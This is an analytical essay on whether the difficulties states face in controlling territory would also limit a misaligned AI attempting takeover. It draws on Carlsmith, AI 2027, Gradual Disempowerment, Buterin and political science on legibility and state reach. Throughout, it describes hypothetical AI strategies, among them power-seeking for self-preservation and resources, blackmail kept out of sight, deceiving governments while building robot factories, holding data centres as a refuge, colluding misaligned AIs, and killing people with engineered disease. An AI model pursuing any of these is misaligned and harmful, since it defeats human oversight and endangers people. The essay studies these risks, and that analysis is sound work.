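# Would a misaligned AI face the same limits states face in controlling territory?

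## The objection and the terms it uses

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain power over humanity's future that humans cannot take back. Researchers who worry about takeover usually have in mind misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Many of their accounts end with such a system in control of the world. Political scientists and historians have spent decades documenting how hard it is to control even a single country. Governments with armies, tax offices and police still lose provinces to rebels, fail to collect taxes and issue orders that people outside the capital ignore. Critics of the takeover scenarios argue that if states have this much trouble controlling one country, an AI should also struggle to control the world.

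The comparison holds only to the extent that an AI would need to do what states try to do, which depends on why the AI would seek power.

### Why a misaligned AI might seek power

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the argument at length, starting from a narrow definition of misaligned behaviour as competent behaviour that comes from faults in a system's objectives. Carlsmith compares it to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. A trading system that loses money because it misjudged a stock is not misaligned in this sense, since it was still trying to do what its designers wanted. Much misaligned behaviour would not threaten anyone's future. An AI in charge of an electrical grid might, because of a flaw in its objectives, send power to only one of two towns during certain storms. That could do real harm, but the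 system would not be hacking into more computers or stopping engineers from taking the grid back.

The step from bad objectives to power-seeking is called instrumental convergence. Money, computing hardware and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a system that makes plans and understands how the world works has a reason to want them. Carlsmith's list of such aims, which he takes from Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro, consists of staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, getting smarter, developing technology and acquiring resources. He also cites a small experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world of movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and gave neither team any direct reward for touching the objects. Both teams learned strategies that depended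 on taking control of the blocks and ramps. This is evidence that training for one goal can produce resource-grabbing as a by-product, though taking blocks in a game is very different from resisting a government.

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that power over people would let an AI use their labour and stop them from switching it off or building a competitor. These two aims require quite different amounts of control. The AI would have to manage people every day to get useful work out of them, while keeping them harmless might only require denying them a few dangerous technologies, much as governments already do.

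Some people who take the argument seriously are not convinced by it. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act on the risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, thought it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger is large or that there is none. In April 2021, Carlsmith put the probability of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at roughly 5%, and a year later he raised it to above 10%.

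Carlsmith reaches his estimate by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, and the objection from state failure concerns only the fifth. A critic can accept the first four, which are that powerful planning systems will become feasible, that people will have strong incentives to build them, that safe versions will be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones, and that some unsafe ones will seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage. The fifth is that some of this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith calls the move from seeking power to getting and keeping it "non-trivial", and notes that factories and laboratories are hard to hide and that chip plants cost billions of dollars. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through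 AI*, Leonard Dung reaches a stronger conclusion in fewer steps. He argues that if AI is able to disempower humanity by 2100, and tries, it will succeed. Here the objection concerns whether AI would have that ability.

### What counts as takeover

A takeover in Carlsmith's sense could involve many AI systems competing and bargaining with one another while humans have no part in the outcome. It does not require a single AI to rule the world. He observes that chimpanzees are disempowered today even though no one person or institution rules the world.

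Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss that people might suffer. Under *domination*, AI systems hold illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise would not. *Incapacitation* is the loss of the means to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and social ties. *Disenfranchisement* is the loss of humanity's influence over where civilisation goes. These losses need not occur together. People might keep their jobs, homes and families for generations but have no influence over civilisation's long-run direction, which would be a takeover without military occupation.

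### Terms from the study of states

*State capacity* is a government's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory. If a parliament bans plastic bags, and shops in the capital comply but market stalls three provinces away don't, the state has capacity in the capital but not in that province.

*Infrastructural power* is the sociologist Michael Mann's 1984 term for the power to reach into daily life and get decisions carried out. For example, a state can have employers deduct income tax from wages, so no collector has to visit each taxpayer. Mann contrasted this with despotic power, the power to decide without consulting anyone. A king could have a courtier beheaded at will and still not know how many people lived in a village at the edge of his realm. The distinction matters for AI because a system that nobody can overrule has despotic power but may have little infrastructural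 power.

*Legibility*, a term from the political scientist James C. Scott, is how well a ruler can identify, locate and measure people, property and activity. A house number, for example, lets a bailiff find a household without having to ask the neighbours, who may lie.

*Territorial control* is the ability to enforce rules in a place and keep rivals from doing so. If a shopkeeper pays a gang for protection instead of relying on the police, the state does not fully control his street. *Insurgency* is organised armed resistance to a ruler by a weaker side that hides among the population. A baker who sells bread to soldiers in the morning may bury a bomb on their patrol route at night, and the soldiers cannot tell him from any other baker.

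### The argument in four steps

Critics have mostly offered the objection in pieces. Put together, it runs:

1. Takeover requires controlling the world's people and land.
2. States, with far greater means, often fail at this.
3. They fail because of poor information, too few enforcers, disloyal agents and dependence on the governed, and intelligence alone does not cure these.
4. So takeover is harder than the scenarios assume.

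Premise 3 combines four separate causes. A ruler may not know who is breaking the rules. A police officer can stand on only one corner at a time. Agents such as tax collectors may keep what they collect, an example of the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting subordinates to do what their superior wants when the superior cannot fully observe them. A ruler who relies on taxes, crops and conscripts depends on people who can withhold all three.

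The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a modern example that supports premises 2 and 3, although he discusses states armed with advanced AI, not an AI acting for itself. He writes that the United States did not lack military capacity in Afghanistan and Iraq but still could not impose the form of government it preferred. He doubts that cleverer messaging would have helped, because people who suspect that a message is machine-made propaganda may resist harder. This example may carry over only partly to a misaligned AI. The United States wanted a working, friendly government, and an AI that only needed Afghans to stay away from certain facilities would have had an easier job.

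*A critique of AI takeover scenarios*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI would need considerable effort to acquire the power of Vladimir Putin, and that even Putin has trouble imposing his will on his own and neighbouring populations.

### Cegłowski's emus and Hoel's chessboard

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made an earlier version of the objection in a talk in Zagreb in October 2016, and published the text as *Superintelligence* (2016) on the site Idle Words. The talk criticizes Bostrom's book of the same name. Much of it covers other topics, such as whether the fear of AI is a kind of religion, but a few of its examples bear on control. He says that Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to massacre emus on behalf of struggling farmers in the 1930s, and that the birds won after avoiding pitched battles and dispersing into the landscape.

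The emus support premise 2, since the smarter, armed side failed against a scattered opponent. His other examples support premise 3. Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into its carrier, and Einstein would have had to use physical force, so intelligence alone does not secure obedience. Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to start making microchips again, because their work depends on everyone else. He is partly joking in all of these examples, and the emu case is weak evidence about a campaign that a government cannot abandon, because Australia had little at stake and could walk away.

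The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published a point-by-point reply titled *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). On the emu example, MIRI argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People went from fighting rats with clubs and cats to using traps, poison and birth control, and have since engineered mosquitoes that could drive their own species extinct. On the cat example, MIRI argues that an AI with an internet connection can hire people, who respond to wages, arguments and blackmail in ways that cats do not.

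Both answers have some merit, but neither fully addresses the objection. People want to get rid of rats and mosquitoes, and nobody is trying to govern them. The comparison counts against premise 1 because it suggests that an AI might remove people, but it leaves open whether an AI could rule them. An AI that hires people faces the principal-agent problem again, because its employees may shirk, steal or go to the police.

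The neuroscientist Erik Hoel focuses on the last clause of premise 3 in his essay *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, in The Intrinsic Perspective. He grants, for the sake of argument, a machine 100 times smarter than a human at every kind of problem that humans solve. An ordinary player would still beat it at chess if it had only a king and pawns. In StarCraft, a strategy video game, a head start of 30 seconds would probably let great human players win consistently, because the game runs at the same speed for both sides however fast the machine thinks. Hoel imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must subdue every nation without dying. He argues that no strategy wins it consistently, because the AI starts with one drone against humanity, a vast chaotic system whose bases already cover the map.

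The conclusion depends almost entirely on the starting position. Few people would deny that a big enough handicap beats any amount of intelligence, but it is unclear how big the handicap would be. Bales describes a very different starting position, in which AI systems are numerous, better than humans in many fields, and already at work inside armies and economies because people put them there. A reader commenting on Hoel's essay made much the same point, suggesting that humanity might simply hand control to AI. Another reader objected that the argument relies heavily on the word "consistently", and that an AI need not predict the weather if its plan works in any weather. That seems right, since a strategy that usually fails is still dangerous if many AI systems make attempts over many years. Hoel also builds premise 1 into the rules of his game by defining victory as the conquest of every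 nation.

### What would defeat each premise

Premise 1 fails if an AI can gain irreversible power while governing few people or none. Some accounts of takeover fit the premise, but others do not. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), misaligned systems may prefer a world where they are fully in control. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people argue about AI risk, maps 14 chains of argument from 12 speakers in which a misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity. The AI in those chains competes with people, overrides them or displaces them, but never has to govern them. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, an essay by a single author, likewise describes the threat as systems that grow more powerful, develop goals incompatible with human survival and gain the ability to carry them out.

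Bales raises another problem for premise 1. Very weak systems could not gain power over humans, and very strong ones might have so little use for human labour and so little to fear from human anger that they would have no reason to rule them. Only an AI between these extremes, in what he calls the Goldilocks zone, has both the ability to control people and a motive for doing it. He leaves open whether such a zone exists. If it is narrow, premise 1 describes only a temporary stage in AI development.

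Premise 2 makes one claim about how often states fail and another about how their means compare with an AI's, and either could be wrong. States also succeed. Most residents of Denmark and Japan pay their taxes and obey the traffic police, and neither government faces an insurgency. If the failures are mostly those of poor states, or of occupiers who cared too little to sustain the effort, they are weak evidence about how a rich and determined ruler would do. Whether states have "far greater means" also depends on timing. They do compared with an AI that has just escaped onto a few rented servers, but they may not compared with one that runs most of the world's factories.

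Defeating premise 3 requires showing that an AI can remove the causes of failure, though not necessarily by intelligence alone. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay about states and their citizens, raises the possibility of robot soldiers that follow orders human soldiers would refuse, cheap methods of finding dissenters, and automated infrastructure that matters more than a broad tax base. Together these would ease all four problems, but they are physical things that must be built and repaired. Informed people disagree about how soon that could happen without human labor, and in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra and Lee differ by decades. Solving one problem may also not be enough, because a ruler who knows exactly who is disobeying still needs enforcers to act on that information.

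The conclusion in step 4 also has a weak point, the phrase "than the scenarios assume", because the scenarios differ. The conclusion is strongest against stories in which superior intelligence automatically leads to control, and much weaker against Carlsmith, who already counts human labour, secrecy and physical infrastructure among the constraints.

### Impossible, slower or different

People who make or answer the objection often shift between three conclusions. One is that takeover is *impossible*. Hoel comes close to claiming this for a lone AI, but the four steps above don't establish it. Saying that states often fail implies that they sometimes succeed, and premise 3 sets no limit on what better information or more enforcers could achieve.

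*A critique of AI takeover scenarios* reaches a more modest conclusion, which is roughly that takeover would be slower. New weapons take years to build and test, whoever designs them (the F-35 took about fifteen years from initial design to production at scale), and manipulating large groups of people is difficult, but the post does not treat these obstacles as necessarily insurmountable. Delay helps only if humans notice what is happening and use the time. Carlsmith doubts they would, and cites climate change, which kept getting worse after scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. An AI might also avoid drawing attention until its odds improved, in which case a slow takeover could go unnoticed for most of its duration.

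The remaining possibility is a different form of takeover. Bales observes that war is costly even for the victor and that nations often gain more from each other through trade, so an AI might pay people instead of coercing them. It might also govern through existing officials and institutions, as empires did under indirect rule. Or it might decide that governing unwilling populations isn't worth the effort, and arrange not to need them. The difficulty of governing people is a reason to expect any of these, and the last would be worse for humanity than the conquest the objection was meant to rule out.

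## What takeover scenarios require an AI to control

Premise 1 of the objection is that takeover requires controlling the world's people and land. But published takeover scenarios end in very different ways, and some leave no one for the AI to control.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that humans can lose this ability without an AI gaining it. If an AI disrupted a country's ports and payment systems so badly that shops ran out of food, people there could no longer reliably feed themselves, yet the AI would have no more power to give them orders than before. Such disruption might be enough for an AI that only wants people out of its way, though it wouldn't help a state that wants taxes and conscripts.

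The scenarios suggest four end states, which require very different things from the AI. An AI could rule a living population, as a conqueror or dictator does. It could gain power through governments and companies that keep running. It could hold only the sites it depends on, such as data centres, power stations and factories, and leave everyone else alone. Or it could kill people, or leave them alive but unable to organise or rebuild.

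| End state | What the AI must see | What it must hold | What it must enforce | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling people | Who lives where, what they produce, who disobeys | All the inhabited land it wants to use | Everyday rules | Indefinitely |
| Power through institutions | What officials, voters and customers will accept | Its place inside offices, firms and armies | Little directly, since officials do the enforcing | Until people can no longer withdraw their support |
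| Holding key sites | Threats to the sites and their supplies | The sites and the links between them | A perimeter | As long as it needs the sites |
| Killing or disabling people | Where people are, and whether they are preparing defences | Weapons, and machines that can replace human workers | Secrecy beforehand | Until survivors cannot recover |

A single scenario can involve several of these in turn, so an AI that ends up governing nobody may first have to govern, or at least manage, many people.

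### Ruling people who would rather not be ruled

A ruler who wants work or taxes from unwilling people has to find them, give them rules and punish those who break them, every day and in every district. Premise 1 fits this case well, but it is hard to find a prominent takeover scenario that ends with an AI forcing people to work or pay taxes.

AI 2027, a month-by-month story that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others released in April 2025, has two endings, which depend on whether a fictional American company, OpenBrain, keeps using its latest AI system after finding signs that it is misaligned. In the "race" ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, people survive, but a small committee of company leaders and officials commands a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the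 best humans in every field. This resembles an AI-enabled coup, in which people seize power with an AI's help, more than a takeover by an AI. The committee would have to govern billions of people, and it would presumably face whatever limits on government the AI could not remove.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to describing a population under AI rule. In its most extreme outcome, people live in a new kind of totalitarian system, and they understand and influence the economy about as much as cattle on an industrial farm do. But farmers keep cattle for meat and milk, whereas the economy in the paper no longer needs human labour. A ruler that didn't need people's labour would have much less to enforce. It would not care about tax evasion or draft-dodging, although it would still care about sabotage.

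Managing people matters more as an intermediate stage of a takeover than as its final state. An AI that starts with no machines of its own depends on human electricians, chip makers and lorry drivers, and has to keep them working until it can replace them.

### Power through institutions that keep running

In the race ending of AI 2027, that stage lasts from about November 2027 to the middle of 2030. OpenBrain's misaligned system, Agent-4, designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, and OpenBrain deploys Agent-5. Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup at the end of 2027, but humans could probably still switch it off. So it works within the political establishment, mostly follows the rules, and uses tactics like blackmail only when it is extremely sure that no one will find out.

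This avoids much of the information problem in premise 3. Tax inspectors have to get facts from people with good reason to lie, but senior officials in the story talk to Agent-5 for hours a day because its advice is so useful. Within months it knows everything important inside OpenBrain and the US government. It also doesn't need its own police, because once it has persuaded the president to open an industrial zone, the government can clear the permits and keep trespassers out.

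AI 2027 says its plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems fair for getting decisions made in Washington, but getting them carried out everywhere else is a different problem. By late 2029, most people in the story either pretend to do their old jobs or live on a luxurious universal basic income. Paying everyone requires a list of everyone and a reliable way to send them money, and many governments have neither. AI 2027 treats this as a problem that superintelligent advisers can manage. In Mann's terms, Agent-5 relies on the considerable infrastructural power of the United States and China, and it could get very little of that power from a government that can't enforce its orders outside the capital.

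Agent-5's rise is an *active* loss of control under the definitions in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the AI itself undermines oversight. Experts disagree about which capabilities an AI would need for this. In a *passive* loss of control, people rely on AI so heavily for decisions and other important functions that they gradually lose control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could permanently disempower humanity, even if no AI ever schemes for power.

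Their argument starts from the claim that states treat people tolerably well because they depend on them. Governments need people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. They also need most people to obey most laws voluntarily, since constant coercion would be unworkable. Citing the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that these needs pushed states to become more inclusive, for example by paying for schools and extending political rights. A weaker form of the same pressure exists where nobody votes. A dictator has to keep the secret police reasonably content, because they can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup.

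AI could remove these reasons one by one. If AI systems produce most of the income, the government can fund itself by taxing their profits, and it loses little when citizens are ill or badly educated. If machines do the work of soldiers and police officers, no soldier or officer can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, people may need an AI to find out what rights they have. Elections could continue throughout. Governments would adopt the technology for ordinary reasons, such as saving on salaries or keeping up with rival states.

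The same reasoning applies to companies. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, so firms profit by selling to people who earn wages. If AI takes over the work and wages dwindle, firms have less reason to make what people want. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may still grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

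The closest real example in the paper is the rentier state, whose government gets most of its income from outside sources such as oil. It can use this money to buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and has less need to listen to taxpayers. The comparison is suggestive but loose. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, so institutions can apparently survive when a government loses some of the dependence on its citizens that helped create them. But even the richest oil monarchies need human soldiers and clerks, so no existing state shows what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

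Redistribution may not help much either. A basic income like the one in AI 2027 would keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would also shift leverage from citizens to the state, because citizens would depend on payments from a government that no longer needed their taxes.

The scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* is awkward for the objection from state failure. Premise 3 treats a ruler's dependence on the governed as an obstacle to an AI. In the paper, that dependence protects people, but ordinary competition between firms and between governments erodes it, so no AI has to overcome it by force or conquer territory that no government already controls.

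State weakness could still slow the process. A family that grows its own food in a district where officials seldom go has less to lose when a ministry automates its staff. Enforcement would also matter again in the extreme outcome. If an AI-run company outbid everyone for a valley and the people living there refused to leave, someone would have to evict them.

### Holding the sites that matter

An AI might not need to control any government if it could secure the few places where it runs. People were making this argument by 2022, and it does not require an AI smarter than humans. Suppose companies are running hundreds of millions of copies of an AI that works about as well as a skilled professional, and the copies turn on humanity together. They would be vulnerable because they run in a limited number of buildings, which people could unplug or bomb. They would need a refuge with its own servers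 and eventually its own factories. Human accomplices could rent the property under ordinary contracts. The AIs would then have to hold it until an attack on them would do too much damage to consider, as is true of many small countries today.

Holding data centres as a refuge is a much smaller task for an AI than governing a population. Governments that have lost the countryside to rebels can often keep the capital and the airport. A refuge that looked like a normal business would also get police protection, courts and a grid connection without having to provide them. But it would be vulnerable because data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement parts from outside. Someone who cannot get past the fence may be able to cut a power line a hundred kilometres away. If the AI also has to guard power lines, roads and chip plants, it begins to need territorial control in the ordinary sense.

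AI 2027 avoids this difficulty by having governments invite the factories in. During 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones in which AI acts as central planner. Very high pay attracts human workers, and Agent-5 directs every detail of their work through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month, and most new manufacturing capacity is used to build more capacity. The robot economy would double in about a year on its own, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster, so the AI benefits from a functioning human society while the arrangement lasts. Both governments want the zones and guard them, so the AI doesn't have to defend them against a hostile population during this period.

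An AI could also use infrastructure to pressure people. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and president of MIRI, argue this in their 2025 book. They expect an AI to begin by paying or blackmailing individuals, and they cite an AI-run account on the social network X that came to hold over $50 million in cryptocurrency after it asked its audience for money to hire a server. Later the AI might gain leverage by hacking the systems that run critical infrastructure, and finally control machinery and robots directly. The cryptocurrency example is decent evidence that an AI can get money, but weaker evidence that it can get people to do dangerous work reliably and keep quiet about it. Threatening infrastructure is also difficult, since an AI that threatens to black out a city has to check whether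 the city has complied, and it may depend on the same power stations.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, November 2026) uses its title term for a situation in which civilian authorities lose some essential form of control over important computing, such as the ability to stop a program, and have no independent way to get it back. The authorities keep their legal powers and may still own the hardware. The concept helps to distinguish control of infrastructure from political power. For example, a defence minister might order a data centre to halt a program and have no way to make it stop. The minister would have lost control of the data centre but would still have a budget and an army, and citizens would not have started obeying the program.

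Political control can fail even while humans still control the machines. Sahoo and Shenk note that AI agents might remain perfectly obedient to a company or a faction after the lawful government has lost control of them. They worked through a small model by hand, ran no experiments, and make no claims about political outcomes, so their paper is useful here mainly for this distinction. An AI that no one can switch off gains an important advantage because it no longer has to hide. But to gain power over humanity's future, it would still need people who depend on it, officials who act for it, or machines that can act in the physical world.

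### Killing or disabling people

The race ending of AI 2027 gives the AI such machines. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs strike a secret bargain and hand over to a joint successor, Consensus-1, which both countries believe is a peace agreement in software form. By early 2030 its factories have filled the special zones and large parts of the ocean, and for about three months it expands around people. Then it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the few survivors. In the shorter version of AI 2027, the attack comes only once there are enough robots. By then the AI has to be self-sufficient, meaning its machines can maintain and expand themselves without human labour.

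An ending like this removes most of the difficulties of governing. An occupying army has to tell insurgents from civilians because it wants the civilians alive and working. Consensus-1 has no reason to keep either group alive, and afterwards it has no taxes to collect or officials to supervise. Its hardest control problem comes earlier, when it has to keep the trust of two governments and their populations for years while it arms itself.

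Disabling people would be more demanding in the long run because survivors might rebuild, so the AI would have to keep watching for signs of recovery, perhaps for generations. But it would have far less to watch for than a state does, since a new chip plant is much easier to spot than an unlicensed market stall.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect human extinction but put less weight on any particular route to it. Their book includes an illustrative story in which, according to The Spectator's review *The end is nigh*, an AI called Sable kills off humanity with an engineered disease and targets AI researchers first. AI Frontiers describes their wider argument as separating "hard calls" about the details from the "easy call" that a superintelligence would win. Similarly, anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human without being able to predict its moves. The objection is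 hard to test against this argument, because a winner whose strategy is unknown might need to control a great deal or almost nothing. The chess comparison also assumes an even start, which Hoel disputed with his king-and-pawns example.

Their comparison with orangutans bears more directly on premise 1. Most people have no ill will toward orangutans, yet people destroy their forests because they want the land. They didn't have to govern, count or win over the orangutans first. The comparison seems right about what an AI might need from humans. It is less convincing about resistance, because orangutans, unlike humans, can't attack the facilities their opponent depends on.

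Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, disputed the ending of AI 2027 in a July 2025 essay, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted and answered point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Setting aside how soon superhuman AI will arrive, Buterin objects that the leading AI in the story becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though the story has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that a world with that much technology should also have cleaner indoor air, quick detection of new infections and stronger immune protection.

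He roughly estimates that better air might cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, telling infected people immediately might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut it 18-fold, within his stated range of 10 to 20, and he thinks that would stop even measles from spreading. The 18-fold figure assumes that the measures work independently, which they may not, and an engineered disease could be worse than measles. But his main point doesn't require a complete defence. He argues that an AI already in a powerful position would have a lot to lose, so a high probability of even partial failure would deter it.

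Buterin lists three conditions for such defences to work. Local authorities must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must be unable to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking. And it must not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to prepare. All three conditions limit the AI's control over people and places before an attack. Premise 1 therefore still partly applies when the AI's plan is to kill everyone. Consensus-1 would have to make sure that France was not protecting itself, even though it would not have to govern France.

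Kokotajlo concedes part of this. He suspects that real events would be less tidy than the story, and could imagine "something more like a messy war". But even if France's power grid and networks withstood the hacking, France would still have to defeat a huge force of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies. He also doubts that anyone would build the defences in time. He imagines the leading AI companies absorbing or crushing their competitors during 2028, leaving the misaligned systems as the only ones able to design good defences. Those systems could make a show of funding defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them.

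In the comments, Kokotajlo feared that a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would lose. Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seemed fine because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned AIs would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why none of them would side with humans and expose the others. Finnveden agreed that humans should try to offer AIs deals to do this, but doubted that they would offer enough.

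Kokotajlo seems right about the war on the story's own assumptions, because a country with good air filters and secure computers is still badly outmatched by an enemy with most of the world's factories. Weisiger's examples of Afghanistan and Iraq suggest that winning the war would not guarantee that the AI could govern France afterwards, but the AI would not need to govern France if it wanted the French dead.

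Buterin's point about deterrence is harder to dismiss. Consensus-1 already waits unusually long before it strikes because it highly prioritises reliable success. Good defences would give it a reason to wait longer, and in the meantime it would have to keep the consent of governments and voters, who might change their minds.

### Which scenarios the objection reaches

The objection that states often fail to control territory applies fully to an AI that wants to rule unwilling people indefinitely, but hardly anyone predicts that. It mostly doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, where existing states do the governing and no AI has to defeat them. It also doesn't apply to the ending of AI 2027 or to the extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares expect. If an AI holds only key sites, how much the objection applies depends on how long its supply lines are and who protects them.

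It has more force against the middle of these stories than against their endings. For about two and a half years, the AI in AI 2027 needs human workers, officials and soldiers to do roughly what it wants, and it needs nearly all of them not to notice why. That is a demanding form of control, even if no one calls it government. How long this period lasts depends mainly on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up scenario, the AI Futures Project explains that 2027 is not its median forecast for superhuman AI, although it was the year the group thought most likely when it published the original story. The group thinks events would unfold in much the same way if they began in 2030 or 2035, because their course depends more on takeoff speed than on the date.

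A critic could therefore replace premise 1 with the weaker claim that an AI must control enough people and land, for long enough, to stop depending on them. If takeoff is fast and two capable governments cooperate, that might mean managing a few thousand officials for a couple of years. If robots take decades to replace human labour, the AI would have to keep power plants staffed, mines open and ports working through many changes of government, including in places where governments struggle to do this.

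## How far states see and reach their own people

According to premise 2, states often fail to control people and land. This can happen because a government doesn't know who lives in a valley or what they grow there. It can also happen when the government knows this but has no official, police officer or usable road within a day's travel.

### Making people countable

James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), which popularised the term legibility, describes how governments tackled their ignorance of their subjects. In medieval England, about 90% of men shared six first names, and few had a surname that their children would inherit. A tax collector looking for John might find ten of them, and the neighbours had no reason to say which one owed money. Measures also varied from place to place. In eighteenth-century France, a *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres in Précy-sous-Thil,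 so officials could not simply add up the wine from two districts.

Governments responded by making people easier to record. A fixed surname let a clerk match a name on a tax roll to the same name in a court file or a list of conscripts. Some governments introduced surnames all at once, as in 1849, when the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered officials to assign them from a printed catalogue.

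Land took more work. In *The Art of Counting the Governed*, Lee and Zhang (2013) retell Scott's example of villages where everyone may gather firewood for the family but nobody may sell it, and where, in times of shortage, a childless wife from another village may have to return to her parents. The villagers understand these rules, but a tax office cannot use them to bill anyone. A land register replaces them with a map of plots, a named owner for each plot and an estimate of its yield. It leaves out the firewood rules, but the tax office can see from it whom to charge. A census similarly helps the army by recording how many young men live in each district.

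The records also changed village life. Once courts recognised only the registered owner of a wood, people who had always gathered firewood there could lose the right to do so.

Scott thinks the trouble starts when planners mistake the simplified record for a full description. They miss local practical knowledge, which he calls *metis*, such as knowing which field floods in a wet spring. German foresters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woodland with even rows of spruce, because timber was the only product in their accounts. The first crop grew well, but later ones did much worse, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. In the 1970s the Tanzanian government moved millions of people into planned villages, often choosing sites for their roads rather than their soil, and farming suffered.

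These disasters support premise 2 less than they seem to. In Scott's account, the worst cases needed simplification together with an ambitious plan to remake society, a government willing to use force, and a population too weak to resist. The plans mostly failed at making people productive, which is only one thing a ruler might want. Scott points out that Soviet collective farms were dreadful at growing food but helped the state take grain from peasants and control them. So a ruler who wants obedience or raw materials can apparently manage with crude information. An AI that needed people to run a chip plant would have to know much more, or let its workers run it their own way, because a chip plant depends on know-how that written plans leave out.

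### Distance and difficult land

A government gains little from knowing about a place it cannot reach. Mann traced infrastructural power to techniques such as writing, coinage, standard weights and fast transport, which let a central government send out orders and learn whether people followed them. He also noted that governments cannot keep these techniques to themselves. Merchants and churches used them too, and rebels now use phones for the same purposes.

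Jeffrey Herbst's *States and Power in Africa* (2000) is about the difficulty of extending power over distance. European kings ruled fairly crowded land, and a peasant who disliked the king often had nowhere else to farm. In much of precolonial Africa, land was plentiful and people were few, so a village could move away from a harsh ruler. Rulers competed for people more than for land, and their authority faded with distance from the capital. Colonial governments mostly spent little on the interior. After independence, other countries recognised the new states' borders whatever happened inside them, so a president could keep a seat at the United Nations without paying for roads and police in a distant province. Geography made distant regions even harder to govern in countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where large groups of people live far from the capital and from one another.

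If Herbst is right, many governments fail to reach people because reaching them costs more than it brings in. They might still be able to do it if they spent enough. An AI with cheap machines, or an unusually strong reason to control a particular place, might decide the expense was worthwhile.

In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), Scott argues that many hill peoples of mainland Southeast Asia and southern China descend from people who fled taxes, forced labour and conscription in the valleys. Their way of life also made them hard to tax. Valley farmers grew irrigated rice, which ripens all at once in a fixed place, so tax collectors and armies knew when and where to find it. Many hill farmers moved their fields every few years and grew root crops, which they could leave in the ground until the soldiers had gone.

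Critics such as the historian Victor Lieberman think Scott explains too much of hill life as an escape from the state. Scott limits his argument to the period before about 1950. After that, all-weather roads, telephones and helicopters made the hills much less of a refuge. Better technology has therefore already overcome some of the limits in premise 2, and digital surveillance may overcome more.

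A state can conquer a region decades before it can govern it. Russia took Central Asia in the late nineteenth century, but Lee and Zhang note that in the mid-1920s Islamic and customary law still governed most of its native inhabitants. When the Soviet authorities banned bride-prices, child marriage and polygamy, they could not enforce the bans outside the main towns. Men kept using mullahs for private ceremonies and often did not report the birth of a child. Lee and Zhang contrast this with Italy, where people also evade the law but have to bribe inspectors or hide income to do it, because the authorities would otherwise come after the money.

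### What a wrong age shows

Lee and Zhang measured this kind of contact using census data. People who don't know their exact age tend to guess a round number, so where many people guess, a census shows too many 40-year-olds and too few 41-year-olds. People usually learn their exact age because they have to give it to officials, for example when they start school, vote or join the army. A birth certificate helps them remember it, and schooling helps them work it out. One Moroccan woman, whose generation had no birth records, could tell a census taker only that she was 60 but not yet 70.

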